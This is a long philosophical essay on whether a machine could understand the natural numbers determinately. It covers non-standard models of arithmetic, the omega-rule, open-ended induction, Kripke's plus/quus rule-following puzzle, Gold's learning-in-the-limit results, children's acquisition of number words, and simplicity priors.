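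These arguments give people good reason not to doubt that they understand "finite", but they don't explain where that understanding comes from. Jared Warren and Daniel Waxman ask this question about human speakers, and anyone trying to give a machine the same understanding would need the answer. The philosopher Stewart Shapiro's defence of second-order logic has a similar limit. He starts from mathematical practice, which treats the natural numbers as one definite structure, and infers that mathematicians can draw on more than first-order logic. We can't start from the same place with a machine, because we are trying to find out whether it has one definite structure in mind.

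### Adding only "finitely many"

We don't need full second-order logic to exclude the extra numbers. We could instead add one expression, "there are finitely many", to first-order logic, and add to PA the axiom that every number has only finitely many numbers below it. If the expression has its ordinary meaning, the resulting theory is categorical.

Another option is the Härtig quantifier, which means "there are exactly as many of these as of those". The new axiom would be that if as many numbers lie below *x* as below *y*, then *x* = *y*. This is false in every non-standard model. If *a* is a non-standard number, *a* and *a* + 1 both have infinitely many numbers below them, and adding one element to an infinite collection does not change its size.

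The logician Stephen Read's objection applies to both additions, because they move the problem from the axioms of arithmetic to the meaning of the logic. A sceptic can ask what makes the machine's symbol mean "finitely many", just as we asked about its numerals.

Speitel replies that we can fix the meaning of an expression without being able to derive everything that follows from it. The rules for "infinitely many" may be incomplete as a proof system and still allow only one interpretation. If so, they define the expression, and "finitely many" is its negation. He argues that we can establish this without appealing to a mysterious mathematical sense.

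If Speitel is right, a machine can mean "infinitely many" even if it can't derive every consequence. But its finite proofs wouldn't show that it meant this. It could still receive the sentences about c one at a time without finding a contradiction. Facts about the rules the machine follows, and about what counts as an interpretation of them, would have to exclude the other interpretations.

### The omega-rule

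The omega-rule allows us to conclude ∀x φ(x) from φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on, with one premise for each standard number. It therefore has infinitely many premises, while an ordinary rule of proof has finitely many.

With this rule added, PA proves every truth of arithmetic. PA alone can already settle any equation between particular numbers. If some number has a property, we can prove this from an example, and if every number has the property, we can prove each instance and apply the rule. For example, PA proves of each number separately that it does not code a proof of 0 = 1, and the rule combines these proofs into a proof of Con(PA).

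The rule also excludes c. It lets us infer from "c is not 0", "c is not 1" and so on that no number is c, which is a contradiction because c is a number.

But this depends on having c in the language. Without such a name, PA with the omega-rule proves exactly the sentences of true arithmetic, which has non-standard models. *Categoricity for an inferential ω-logic* (2026) also notes that the rule guarantees that some model has only standard numbers, but not that every model does.

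The paper avoids this by starting from the rule instead of from models. It takes as basic that the rule never leads from truths to a falsehood, and uses this to work out when "every number has this property" is true. With that meaning for "every", the axioms characterise the numbers uniquely. *Carnapian Frameworks and Categoricity of Arithmetic via Inferential ω-logics* (2026) mentions another proposal, to make the rule open-ended so that it also applies to vocabulary speakers add later. A name for a non-standard number would then produce the contradiction above.

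The most serious objection concerns the words "and so on". The rule needs a premise for each standard number and no others. If someone understood "each number" in a non-standard way, the premises would include one for c itself, "c is not c". That premise is false, so the rule would not apply and the contradiction would disappear. Button and Walsh make a similar objection to the infinitely long sentence "everything is 0, or 1, or 2, etc.", because anyone who understands its "etc." already understands the sequence of numbers.

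A supporter can answer that a reasoner that simply follows the rule doesn't have to interpret a description of it. *Carnapian Frameworks and Categoricity of Arithmetic via Inferential ω-logics* defends its versions of the rule as non-circular, and accepts that it is natural to draw on informal mathematical concepts when setting up a theory that characterises the numbers.

A finite machine can't follow the omega-rule, since it would have to finish infinitely many proofs before drawing the conclusion. We could instead give it a program that produces a proof of φ(n) for any given n, and let it infer ∀x φ(x) from the program. But the machine would first have to establish that the program works for every n, which is another claim about all numbers. If the machine must prove that claim from a fixed set of axioms, a computer can list everything the machine will ever accept, so Gödel's theorem applies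 again.

### Open-ended induction

Charles Parsons, Vann McGee and Shaughan Lavine have defended a commitment that is easier to carry out. In PA, the induction template applies only to formulas in the language of arithmetic. On their view, someone who understands numbers also accepts induction for any vocabulary later added to the language.

Suppose such a speaker meets a non-standard model and learns a new word, "ordinary", that is true of exactly its standard elements. Induction for this word implies that every number is ordinary, so the speaker must conclude that the extra elements aren't numbers. A speaker who accepted only PA's original list of axioms would have no induction axiom for "ordinary" and no reason to reject the extra elements.

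We could give a machine this commitment in a few lines of code. Whenever a new predicate enters the language, the code would add the induction axioms for formulas that contain it. Engineers could read the code and check that it does this.

The commitment rules out more or less depending on which words someone could add. If there could be a word for any collection whatever, open-ended induction is second-order induction without the "for all X" at the front. Button and Walsh, following Field and others, regard this version as a change of notation. It is categorical, but only because it assumes the same understanding of "any collection" as before.

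If we count only the words the machine acquires, then at every stage it has a first-order theory with non-standard models. Teaching it the word "ordinary" doesn't help because, like "standard" in the previous section, the word could also apply to the extra elements in those models. To exclude them, "ordinary" would have to apply to exactly the standard numbers, and we would have to explain how it came to do so.

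Hartry Field has raised another difficulty. If two people compare their numbers, each needs the other to accept induction for the words that they bring to the conversation, and Field questions what entitles either speaker to assume this. One reply is that when communication goes well, speakers learn each other's words and use them in their own reasoning. With machines, we can check which induction axioms each program generates. But this only shows that the programs reason alike, and their words could still refer to a non-standard structure.

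### Proving uniqueness from inside

Parsons used open-ended induction to prove that two speakers' numbers match without saying anything about models. He imagined two people, Kurt and Michael, who each have their own words for "number", "zero" and "successor". Write PA(N, 0, S) for the second-order sentence that the things that are N, with 0 and S, obey the axioms of arithmetic. Kurt and Michael can each prove

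(PA(N_K, 0_K, S_K) ∧ PA(N_M, 0_M, S_M)) → their two number sequences are isomorphic,

where K marks Kurt's words and M marks Michael's. The proof is Dedekind's pairing again, but Kurt and Michael carry it out within their shared language, using ordinary second-order proof rules. It doesn't matter whether "all collections" has its full interpretation. Logicians call this internal categoricity, and Dedekind's theorem about full models is an external result.

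If Kurt accepts a sentence of arithmetic and Michael rejects the matching sentence, they can prove that one of them is wrong. The proof is finite, so two machines that shared a language could check it and reach the same conclusion. Gruza and Łełyk study versions of this result for first-order theories, and these also don't require the full interpretation of second-order logic.

The internal categoricity theorem is true in every Henkin model, including those with non-standard numbers. In a non-standard model, Kurt's numbers and Michael's numbers both have extra chains, and the pairing matches each of Kurt's chains with one of Michael's. The theorem only compares numbers within a single model, so it can be true in two Henkin models whose numbers don't match each other.

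Internal categoricity is a statement about numbers and collections, not about words or how they refer to things. Button and Walsh therefore conclude that it cannot answer the sceptic or explain how mathematical words get their meaning. They value it instead because it lets speakers who can understand each other establish that they are doing the same arithmetic.

Parsons himself answered the sceptic differently. He thought that we ultimately have to rely on our own language, in which "27" refers to 27. We could program a machine to print "'27' refers to 27" too, but that sentence is true whichever structure the machine's words refer to, because any change in what "27" refers to also changes what the sentence says it refers to.

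Button and Walsh later argued in a book that internal categoricity does show arithmetic to be determinate. Kearney (2020), in *Mathematical Determinacy and Internal Categoricity*, objects that their argument needs a further premise, the Common System Assumption, which he says begs the question. Henkin models illustrate why such a premise might be needed. If Kurt and Michael reason about the same collections, they can prove that their numbers match. But if "all collections" covers different collections for each of them, each can still prove the theorem in his own language even if Kurt's numbers are standard and Michael's are not.

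## What do finitely many examples leave open?

Children usually learn arithmetic by doing sums that somebody corrects, rather than from Peano's axioms, and engineers train neural networks on sums with the answers filled in. In both cases, the teacher can give only finitely many examples. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Kripke argued that finitely many uses of a word like "plus" don't settle what it means. He presented this as Wittgenstein's argument "as it struck Kripke".

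### Plus and quus

Suppose you have only ever added numbers smaller than 57. Someone now asks you for 68 + 57, and you answer 125. A sceptic tells you that the right answer was 5, because by "plus" you have always meant another function, quus:

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57;
x quus y = 5, otherwise.

Every sum you have done so far fits addition, but it fits quus equally well, a function that matches addition on those sums and differs from it on others. Verheggen, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, puts the challenge by asking what makes you so sure that you meant plus in the past.

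The sceptic agrees that 125 is the sum of 68 and 57, and grants that you remember everything you did and never miscalculate. The dispute is about what you meant by "plus". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*, the sceptic will accept any kind of fact about you, physical or mental, that made "plus" stand for addition. But the fact has to rule out that you meant quus, and it has to show that you ought to answer 125, not just that you will.

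You might reply that you learned a method for adding x and y: count out x marbles, count out y more, push the heaps together and count them all. The sceptic answers that by "count" you meant "quount", which gives the same answer as counting unless one of the heaps had 57 marbles or more, in which case it gives 5. If you explain "count" by a further rule, the sceptic reinterprets that rule too. Putnam's "just more theory" reply, from the previous section, works the same way.

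Another reply is that meaning addition is a basic state of mind, which we can't explain in terms of anything else. Kripke thought this might be impossible to refute, but he called it desperate. It leaves unexplained how a state of a finite mind could already cover infinitely many sums. It is also no help to someone building a machine, since it doesn't tell them what to build. (The reply that addition is simpler than quus has more to offer, and the next section takes it up.)

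### What you would have said

Even if you have never added 68 and 57, you would have said "125" if asked. Philosophers call this a disposition. Fragility is also a disposition, since a glass can be fragile even if nobody ever drops it. On one view, you meant plus because you were disposed to give sums. A network's dispositions are easier to find out than a person's, because we can run a copy of it on 68 + 57.

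Dispositions do exclude quus, but Kripke replied that they are finite too, because some numbers are so long that you would die before you finished reading them. He defined another function, which we can call skaddition, that fits all your dispositions. It gives the sum when the numbers are small enough for you to have any disposition to add them, and 5 otherwise.

A defender can say that you would still give the sum if you had a bigger brain and a much longer life. Kripke replied that we have no idea what you would do. You might go insane or start following a rule like quus. We could add the condition that you carry out your intention to add, but the sceptic was asking what makes it an intention to add.

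Mistakes are also a problem for dispositional accounts of meaning. Someone might regularly answer 10 to 6 + 5, 11 to 6 + 6 and 12 to 6 + 7. Most of us would say this person means plus and keeps getting it wrong. But if we read the function off the answers, the person is computing some other function and never makes a mistake. The same goes for a network that drops a carry in long sums. Kripke thought nearly all the objections to dispositional accounts come down to this one: dispositions determine what someone will say, while meaning is supposed to determine what they should say. Several philosophers, including Simon Blackburn and Paul Horwich, have defended dispositional accounts against him.

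### The machine's program

Quus seems easier to rule out for a computer than for a person, because we can read the computer's program. If its circuits compared each number with 57, an engineer could find the comparison, so inspection can exclude quus for numbers the machine can handle. Kripke's argument about machines concerns numbers the machine can't handle and cases where it breaks. Suppose an adding machine prints "5" for some very large sum. We would call this a malfunction, but *Kripke contra computationalism* (Feser 2012) explains that whether it is one depends on which program the machine is running, which is what we were trying to determine.

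Ramos-Díaz (2026), in *A New Problem for Naturalizing Logico-Mathematical Knowledge?*, develops the point with a wire, an example he takes from the computer scientist Edward Stabler. If *n* pulses of voltage go in at one end, *n* pulses come out at the other, so Stabler counts the wire as computing the identity function, which returns whatever number it receives. Suppose the wire can carry at most ten pulses, and nothing comes out if more go in. We could call it a limited identity machine, or a perfect machine for "quidentity", which returns *n* up to 10 and 0 after that. (Ramos-Díaz writes "less than 10", but his wire does transmit ten pulses.) Physics explains why nothing comes out when eleven pulses go in, but it doesn't classify this as a failure. On a planet where everyone used quidentity, a wire that passed eleven pulses would be the faulty one.

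The same question arises with real computers. An adder that stores its results in eight bits has room for the numbers 0 to 255, and if it discards any bits that don't fit, it gives 44 for 200 + 100. Programmers use both ordinary addition and addition that starts again from 0 after 255, so whether 44 is an error depends on which one the designer wanted.

In *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, Stabler (1987) proposes that a device computes a function if physical laws guarantee the right outputs, provided the device keeps operating normally for long enough. He claims that this kind of account avoids Kripke's criticisms without becoming circular. Ramos-Díaz, following the philosopher Jeff Buechner, disagrees because what counts as operating normally depends on which function the device is meant to compute.

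I think Stabler is right about part of this. We can describe a condition in purely physical terms, such as "the wire doesn't decay", and then use physics to predict what the wire would do. That is much more definite than guessing what a person with a gigantic brain would do. But we can also use physics to predict what the wire does when it decays, and we ignore those cases because we wanted an identity machine.

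Kripke held that a machine has a definite program only because of what its designers intended. *A Sceptical Paradox for Computational Artefacts* describes a similar view as the prevailing one in the philosophy of computer science. On this view, an artefact's function is whatever its specification lays down, and the specification states the designer's intentions mathematically. But the sceptic can then ask what made the designer's "+" mean addition. Ramos-Díaz concludes that human reasoning must involve more than matter, because people evidently do follow definite rules. But a non-physical power would also have to cover infinitely many cases, and he doesn't explain how it could.

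The builders of a neural network intend it to add, although none of them wrote the rule it uses. Their intention gives us a reason to call a dropped carry a mistake. It doesn't show that the network intends anything, just as a clockmaker's wish for a clock to keep the right time doesn't show that the clock wishes for anything.

### Correction by other people

Kripke's own solution, which he attributes to Wittgenstein, concedes that no fact about you makes "plus" mean addition. Other people can still be entitled to say you mean addition if your answers agree with theirs often enough. When a customer asks for five red apples and the grocer counts out five, each has reason to think the other means five by "five". Other people's corrections also give the word "wrong" a use, so on this view whatever seems right to someone who has always lived alone is right.

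Blackburn objected that a community is finite too. Its members will only add finitely many numbers, so everything they would all say fits a version of skaddition whose limit is set by the community's abilities instead of one person's. And if one person has no standard of correctness beyond what seems right to them, a community has none beyond what seems right to everyone. Kripke could consistently reply that he had given up looking for a fact that excludes skaddition, but then correction doesn't supply one.

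According to Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, an ongoing practice holds a speaker to a rule, while a language model under test faces only a benchmark, a fixed record of judgements about fixed cases. This difference need not be permanent, since users can complain about a model's answers and engineers can retrain it. Even then, people would correct only the answers somebody checked.

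### Gold's model of learning

Kripke's argument considers the examples at a single moment, but a learner can keep receiving examples and revise its guess. In 1967, E. Mark Gold proposed a mathematical model of this called identification in the limit. He developed it for languages, treated as sets of sentences, but it works for any sets, including sets of numbers. *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science* (Johnson 2004) gives a simple version.

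- A *text* for a set is an endless sequence of members of the set. Every member appears at least once, in any order, and repeats are allowed.
- A *learner* is any function that takes the examples so far and returns a guess about which set they come from.
- A learner *identifies* a set if, on every text for that set, there comes a point after which it always guesses that set.
- A learner identifies a class of sets if it identifies every set in the class.

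The learner has unlimited time, and it doesn't have to know when it has arrived at the final guess.

A learner sees numbers from an unknown set and has to identify the set, which is either ℕ, the set of all natural numbers, or one of the finite sets {0}, {0, 1}, {0, 1, 2} and so on. If the only possibilities were the finite sets, the learner could always guess {0, …, m}, where m is the largest number seen so far. This strategy fails for ℕ, because the guess would keep changing. A learner that always guessed ℕ would fail for every finite set. Could a cleverer learner identify all the finite sets and ℕ as well?

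Gold's theorem implies that no learner can identify both ℕ and every finite set {0, …, n} from positive examples alone. For any learner, we can construct a text (a sequence listing all the members of one of these sets, with repetitions allowed) on which it fails.

1. Show it 0 again and again. If this went on forever, it would be a text for {0}, so at some point the learner must guess {0}. Stop there.
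2. Now show it 1 again and again. The whole sequence, continued in this way, would be a text for {0, 1}, so at some point the learner must guess {0, 1}. Stop there.
3. Go on in the same way. Once the learner has guessed {0, …, n}, show it n + 1 until it guesses {0, …, n + 1}.

Each stage ends after finitely many examples, so every natural number eventually appears and the complete sequence is a text for ℕ. But the learner guesses {0}, later {0, 1}, later {0, 1, 2}, and so on, never settling on ℕ. This contradicts the assumption that it identifies ℕ.

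The proof holds whatever the learner's memory or intelligence, and even if the learner isn't a program. Johnson stresses this because several psychologists and philosophers had thought that a learner with suitable biases could avoid the result. For example, a learner that switches its guess to ℕ after seeing a thousand different numbers would be wrong if the set were {0, …, 5000}. Treating a number's absence from the examples as a hint that it isn't in the set doesn't help either, because such a learner is still a function from examples to guesses.

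Dana Angluin later found the general condition for learning from texts. Each set in the class must have a finite sample that doesn't fit inside any smaller set in the class. ℕ has no such sample here, because any finite sample fits inside the smaller set {0, …, m}, where m is the largest number in the sample.

Gold's theorem is compatible with a learner learning ℕ. As Johnson points out, any single set is trivially learnable by a learner that always guesses it. The difficulty comes from the other sets the learner must consider, and a builder can exclude those. For example, Peano's rule that every number has a successor which is also a number excludes every finite set.

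The order of the examples matters too. The proof uses a very strange text, in which the teacher repeats each number until the learner is convinced. Suppose instead that the teacher always counts up from 0 and, if the set is finite, starts again from 0 after the last number. The learner can then guess ℕ until it hears a second 0, and after that guess the finite set it has heard. Johnson argues on similar grounds that the theorem has little to do with how children learn, since they need to cope only with normal surroundings.

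In another respect, Gold's model makes learning too easy, because it sets no limit on how many examples the learner can see. Johnson cites an estimate that a child acquires a language after about 4,280,000 sentences. If the learner must decide after *n* examples, it can fail even with only two possible sets, if they overlap. The teacher gives *n* examples that belong to both, waits for the guess, and then continues with examples from the set the learner didn't choose.

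### Negative examples

Gold also studied teachers, which he called informants, who eventually present every number and label it as in the set or outside it. A simple strategy now works for our class. The learner guesses ℕ until a number is labelled "outside", and after that guesses {0, …, m}, where m is the largest number labelled "in" so far. If the set is ℕ, no number is ever labelled "outside", so the guess is right from the start. If the set is {0, …, n}, both n and some larger number will eventually appear, and from then on the guess is right.

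Gold proved the stronger result that, with an informant, a single program can identify every set in a very large class, the primitive recursive sets. A set is primitive recursive if its membership can be decided by a program that fixes the number of passes through each loop before the loop starts. No single program can identify every set whose membership can be decided by some program, even with an informant.

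With sums, the teacher doesn't need to label anything as wrong. Two numbers have only one sum, so a learner given "68 + 57 = 125" can also infer that the answer isn't 5. Suppose the possible functions are addition and every version of quus, with any number *k* in place of 57. The learner can guess addition until it sees an answer that isn't the sum, then guess the version of quus with the largest *k* that fits all the examples so far. If the examples eventually include every pair of numbers, the learner will settle on the right function. Gold's theorem therefore doesn't rule out learning addition.

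But the learner has never seen enough examples to exclude all the alternatives. After a million correct sums, it guesses addition, and it is right if the examples do come from addition, but every version of quus with a large enough *k* would have produced the same million examples.

### Does this answer Kripke?

Barman and colleagues argue that a learner of this kind doesn't answer the sceptic, even though it gets from finite examples to a general rule. Arguments about learning in the limit, they write, assume that the words keep the same meaning while the learner checks more and more cases, and the sceptic disputes this assumption.

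The paper's appendix makes two slips in arguing for this point. It states that we can compute a claim in the limit only if one program can list the cases where it is true and another can list the cases where it is false. Whether a computer program stops is a counterexample. We can judge this in the limit by guessing that the program doesn't stop, running it step by step, and changing the guess if it does. The guess changes at most once and is eventually right. But Alan Turing showed in 1936 that we cannot decide in general which programs stop, so no program can list all the ones that never do. The appendix also defines a guess about whether every number has some property, and states that the guess need not settle. It always settles, because it is defined as "yes" until a number without the property turns up and "no" from then on.

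The main argument doesn't depend on either slip, and it seems correct to me. Gold's model starts with a set and a text that comes from it. When we say our learner will settle on addition, we assume that all its examples, including those it hasn't seen yet, are sums. The sceptic asks what makes that true of someone's use of "plus". In using the model, we also assume that the learner's guesses have definite meanings. If its guess is the word "addition", or a program that adds, the sceptic can ask why that word or program doesn't stand for quus.

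Engineers who know a learner's method can still use Gold's model to prove that the learner would give up any version of quus once an example contradicted it. This is a fact about what the learner would do with unlimited time and memory, so using it to answer the sceptic repeats the appeal to dispositions.

Barman and colleagues consider learners that give roughly equal probability to any two cases outside the range of their training data. They report a formal result that such learners cannot learn certain general claims, even if allowed to revise their answer once. This is much less surprising than Gold's theorem, because a learner with no preference among new cases has no basis for extending a rule to them. Experiments are needed to tell whether trained networks resemble such learners, and a later section describes the ones Barman and colleagues ran.

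### An infinite table

So far the trouble has been that the examples run out. Suppose they didn't, and a machine could somehow consult an infinite table with the correct sum of every pair of ordinary numerals:

0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 1 + 0 = 1, …, 68 + 57 = 125, …

This would exclude quus, which disagrees with the table at 68 + 57. It would also exclude skaddition and every other finite deviation, since each disagrees with the table somewhere.

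The table would not exclude non-standard numbers. Every line belongs to true arithmetic, so it also holds in the non-standard models of true arithmetic. The extra elements of those models never appear in the table, because numerals name only standard numbers.

The table rules out less than PA does. For example, we can add an extra object, ∞, to the ordinary numbers, and define the successor of ∞ as ∞ and any sum that includes ∞ as ∞. Every line of the table is still true, since the sums of ordinary numbers haven't changed. PA rules this structure out because it implies that no number is its own successor.

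We could add a table of products, and then every other true first-order sentence about numbers. That would exclude ∞, but the resulting theory would just be true arithmetic again.

Negative examples don't help here, although they solved the problem about the finite sets, where the informant could show the learner a number outside {0, …, n}, such as n + 1. To exclude a non-standard number in the same way, a teacher would have to show it to the machine and say that it isn't a natural number, but no numeral names it. Sentences such as "2 + 2 is not 5" don't exclude non-standard numbers either, because they are also true in the non-standard models.

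Suppose that in Gold's model one hypothesis is the standard numbers, the other is a non-standard model of true arithmetic, and the examples are true positive or negative statements about ordinary numerals. Both hypotheses allow exactly the same endless sequences of examples. If a learner settles on one hypothesis, it would have settled on the same one had the other been correct, so no learner can identify both. With addition and quus, by contrast, a long enough sequence always contains an example that tells them apart.

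This also limits what the replies to Kripke could achieve. Suppose the appeal to dispositions succeeded completely, and an ideal speaker would give the right answer to every sum, however long the numbers. Those answers, which make up the infinite table, would show that the speaker didn't mean quus or skaddition, but they would fit a non-standard model just as well as the standard numbers.

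## Do counting and a preference for simple rules fill the gap?

Children learn to count from a limited number of examples, and nearly all of them end up using number words as adults do. Something must steer them away from the endless alternatives that fit the same examples. Some psychologists think children notice a pattern in the counting words themselves. Others have built computer models of a learner that prefers simple rules. An engineer could give a machine either kind of help.

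### How children get past "three"

Many children can recite the number words up to "six" or higher before they know what the words mean. *Bootstrapping in a language of thought* (Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman, 2012) describes how they then learn the meanings one at a time. A child who has learned only "one" and "two" will hand over one or two toys when asked, but will give a handful when asked for three or more. Children take about a year to learn the meanings of the first three or four words. Then, at about three and a half, they suddenly seem to understand all the rest.

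The psychologist Susan Carey calls what happens at this point bootstrapping. In *Bootstrapping & the origin of concepts* (2004), she describes it as a uniquely human ability that explains much more than counting. The memorised number words are at first nearly meaningless sounds in a fixed order. But the child knows that "two" comes right after "one", and that a set of two has one more object than a set of one. The same goes for "three" and "two". From these few cases, the child concludes that the next word in the list always means one more, so "four" must mean one more than three, and so on to the end of the list.

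### A list that goes round

In *Giving the boot to the bootstrap*, Rips, Asmuth and Bloomfield (2006) object that this conclusion fits number systems very unlike ours. They imagine three-year-old twins, Fran and Jan, who can both recite the words up to "nine" and know what "one", "two" and "three" mean. Both conclude that the next word in the list means one more than the word before it. Fran then learns the usual words after "nine", but a parent teaches Jan that after "nine" comes "none", then "one" again, then "two". Shown eleven cookies, Fran says "eleven" and Jan says "one".

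Jan hasn't broken the rule. Whenever someone adds a cookie to the plate, she moves to the next word in her list. But her system has only ten numbers, arranged in a circle like the hours on a clock.

The problem resembles Kripke's puzzle about quus, but Rips and colleagues think it is more specific. Someone who wonders whether "plus" means plus or quus is comparing two rules that both have answers for large numbers. When the twins draw their conclusion, neither has learned how the list continues after "nine", so "the next word" has no content for them beyond that point.

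Three conditions would fix this. The first word never comes after another word, no two words have the same next word, and we can reach every word in the list by starting at the first and repeatedly moving to the next. These are close to Dedekind's axioms for the natural numbers. Rips and colleagues argue that a child who knew all this would already have the concept of number and would not need bootstrapping to get it.

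Margolis and Laurence (2008), in *How to learn the natural numbers*, reply that the story starts Jan with too vague a meaning for "two". Rips and colleagues wrote that "two" refers to "a property" of collections with two objects. But such collections have many properties, including containing either two or twelve objects. If children learn that "two" means exactly two, and that the next word after a word for *n* means *n* + 1, they won't learn a number system that loops back to its start. To explain how children could represent exactly two, Margolis and Laurence suggest an inborn mechanism with a separate output for each of the first three or four numbers.

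They also say the child doesn't have to know the axioms, just as people can think about water without knowing that it is H₂O. The three conditions aren't enough if they concern only the words. Jan could learn the ordinary list, which never repeats, and still take "eleven" to mean the same as "one". She would then call a plate of eleven cookies both "eleven" and "one".

In *Do children learn the integers by induction?*, Rips, Asmuth and Bloomfield (2008) answer with a new list of number words in which "one" to "nine" have their usual meanings. The words from "ten" to "nineteen" form a loop, so "ten" follows both "nine" and "nineteen" and means ten, twenty, thirty and so on.

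The revised rule excludes this list if each word names just one size and "one more" has its ordinary meaning. "Ten" would have to mean both ten, because it follows "nine", and twenty, because it follows "nineteen". But Rips and colleagues point out that adding one is also a valid operation within the looped system. To reject the loop, the child must already take "one more" to give a new size every time. They ask why a child would think so, when it might seem more plausible that we eventually run out of things to add.

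At least one real child came to believe that the numbers are circular without being tricked into it by a parent. A six-year-old, recorded as D.S. in a 1991 thesis by P. M. Hartnett, explained that the numbers go up to "million and ninety-nine" and then start again from zero. When the experimenter suggested a million one hundred, D.S. replied, "Well, I wish there was a million and one hundred, but there isn't."

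Replying to her critics in *Math Schemata and the Origins of Number Representations* (2008), Carey agrees with much of what they say. She describes simple counting as the first system that represents "even a finite subset of the natural numbers", which is a more modest claim than saying that counting gives a child all of them.

An engineer can avoid the problem of the list, since a few lines of code can produce the next numeral after any numeral without ever returning to an earlier one. But the programmer has then supplied the structure that the child was supposed to discover. Nothing so far excludes non-standard numbers. Of the three conditions, only the last would, and only if "reach" means reach in finitely many steps, which first-order axioms cannot express. In a footnote, Rips and colleagues cite non-standard models as a sign of how hard it is to specify all the natural numbers and nothing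 else.

### When "one more" becomes general

Children don't seem to grasp the whole system in one moment of insight, because they can count a set of objects long before they know that adding an object always takes them one word further. *Starting small* (Schneider, Pankonin and colleagues, 2021) reports that most American children can count sets by the age of three and a half, but grasp that this rule holds for any set only at around six. Before that, they know it for some numbers and not for others. For example, a child may count five blocks correctly without knowing that one more block makes six.

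Schneider, Sullivan and colleagues (2021) report similar ages in *What Counts?*, with many children able to count sets by age four and to understand the effect of adding one at five and a half to six. Cheung, Rubenson and Barner (2016), in *To infinity and beyond*, found that children don't extend the rule to all possible numbers until years after they learn to count.

This counts against the version of bootstrapping in which learning to count is itself the discovery that every number has a successor. It leaves open a slower version, in which children first master the counting procedure and later notice what it implies. That later step must draw on more than the few number words whose meanings the child learned one by one, since the child has known those for about two years by then.

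The delay should also make us careful about machines. A system that counts objects correctly may have only the procedure, so its success doesn't show that it treats "one more" as a rule for all numbers. (Experiments on whether neural networks extend the rule are a matter for the next section.)

### A learner that writes programs

Piantadosi and colleagues built a computer model of a child learning number words, partly to show that bootstrapping is not circular. The learner's guesses are short programs that take a set of objects and return a number word. It builds them from a fixed stock of basic operations:

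- tests for whether a set has exactly one, two or three members;
- operations on sets, such as picking out one member or removing it;
- "and", "or", "not" and "if";
- moving to the next or previous word in the memorised list, and checking whether two words are the same;
- recursion, which lets a program use itself on another set.

The stock doesn't include an operation that turns the meaning of one number word into the meaning of the next. But the learner can write this program:

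*If the set has one member, say "one". Otherwise, remove a member, find the word for what is left, and say the next word.*

Given three ducks, the program removes one and looks for the word for two ducks. To find that, it removes another and looks for the word for one duck, which is "one". It then moves to the next word in the list, "two", and then to "three".

A different program returns "one" for one object, "two" for two, and nothing definite for larger sets, like a child who has learned only two number words. The learner can also write programs whose number words repeat in a cycle. One of these works like the counting program, but first checks whether the word for the set minus one object is "five". If so, it returns "one", so it labels six ducks "one" and seven ducks "two".

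The learner chooses between programs by Bayes's rule, multiplying each program's prior probability (how probable it was before any examples) by how well it predicts the examples. Short programs that reuse the same parts have higher prior probabilities, and recursive programs receive an extra penalty. In the first run Piantadosi and colleagues present, this penalty makes recursive programs about 72 billion times less probable at the start.

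The examples are pairs of a word and a set of objects. Their frequencies come from transcripts of people talking to children between 20 and 40 months old, in which "one" is far more common than "two", and "two" is more common than "three". Some of the words are wrong, because children mishear or look at the wrong objects. In the main run, the speaker uses the right word in 77.5 per cent of cases.

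A program that makes no definite prediction gives each of the ten words a probability of 10 per cent. The counting program gives the right word 77.5 per cent and each wrong word 2.5 per cent. Each example with a set of four or more therefore multiplies the odds by about 3.6, on average, in favour of the counting program over one that stops at three. Around twenty such examples cancel the penalty for recursion, if we ignore other differences between the programs. But large sets are rare in the transcripts, so the learner first goes through the stages seen in children, getting "one" right, then "two", then "three", before it switches to counting and gets all ten words right at once.

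After 200 examples, the counting program is the most probable, at about 39 per cent, and the next two are longer ways of writing the same rule. Circular programs do badly because they need an extra test, which makes them longer, and because they give the wrong word for every set larger than their circle. When the researchers labelled the sets in circles of five, the same learner found the circular program, although they had to adjust its search to try such programs more often. So the setup did not rule out every alternative to ordinary counting.

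Piantadosi and colleagues argue that a circular rule's extra length would count against it even if the circle were so large that children never saw a set big enough to refute the rule. This answers the story of Jan, provided that Jan hears the ordinary list. But the list is built into the model, which learns only which word goes with which set. If "next" led from "fifty" back to "one", the model's counting program would be circular too. The researchers leave this problem open, but suggest that the same preference for simple rules could help, because it would be surprising if "next" produced a new word fifty times and then an old one.

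The model also may not do what Carey described. In Carey's account, the child draws an analogy from the first few number words. The model switches to counting only because its data include larger number words that simpler programs can't predict, and if the data included only the first three words, it would never switch. In *Can statistical learning bootstrap the integers?*, Rips, Asmuth and Bloomfield (2013) grant that the model learns the words roughly as children do, but question whether this is bootstrapping in Carey's sense. For someone building a machine, the name matters less than whether the method works, which depends on the basic operations and the examples.

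*Cognitive Primitives and Bayesian Number Word Learning* (Riley, Savelson and Singh, 2023) tested the model with other basic operations and other word frequencies. The model needed very restricted choices of both to reach the natural numbers through the stages seen in children.

### What a distant threshold costs

We can apply the same preference to far more than number words. The Solomonoff prior, named after the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, covers every sequence that a program can produce. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, gives the definition. Choose a programming language and write each program as a string of bits. A program that is ℓ bits long has weight 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves the weight. The prior for a sequence *b* is the sum of the weights of the programs whose output starts with *b*:

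λ(*b*) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(ρ)),

where ρ ranges over these programs, leaving out any that merely add unused bits to a shorter one. If a sequence starts with ten zeros, for example, a program that prints zeros forever is shorter than one that prints ten zeros and then ones. The learner therefore expects another zero.

Now compare addition with rules like quus. In the programming language Python, the sum of x and y is `x+y`. A rule that gives the sum when both numbers are below N, and 5 otherwise, is

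`x+y if max(x,y)<N else 5`

This takes 20 more characters, plus however many it takes to write N. At eight bits for each character, the extra cost looks like this:

| Threshold N | How the program writes it | Extra characters | Extra bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | `57` | 22 | 176 |
| 1 followed by 100 zeros | `10**100` | 27 | 216 |
| 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros | `10**10**100` | 31 | 248 |
| a typical number of 1,000 digits | all 1,000 digits | 1,020 | 8,160 |

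A more compact language would give smaller figures but the same pattern. The exception adds a fixed number of bits, plus roughly the length of the shortest description of N. For most numbers, that description is about as long as N written in binary, but some enormous numbers have very short descriptions. The threshold in the third row has more digits than there are atoms in the observable universe, yet it takes only 72 bits more than Kripke's 57, and far fewer bits than a typical 1,000-digit number.

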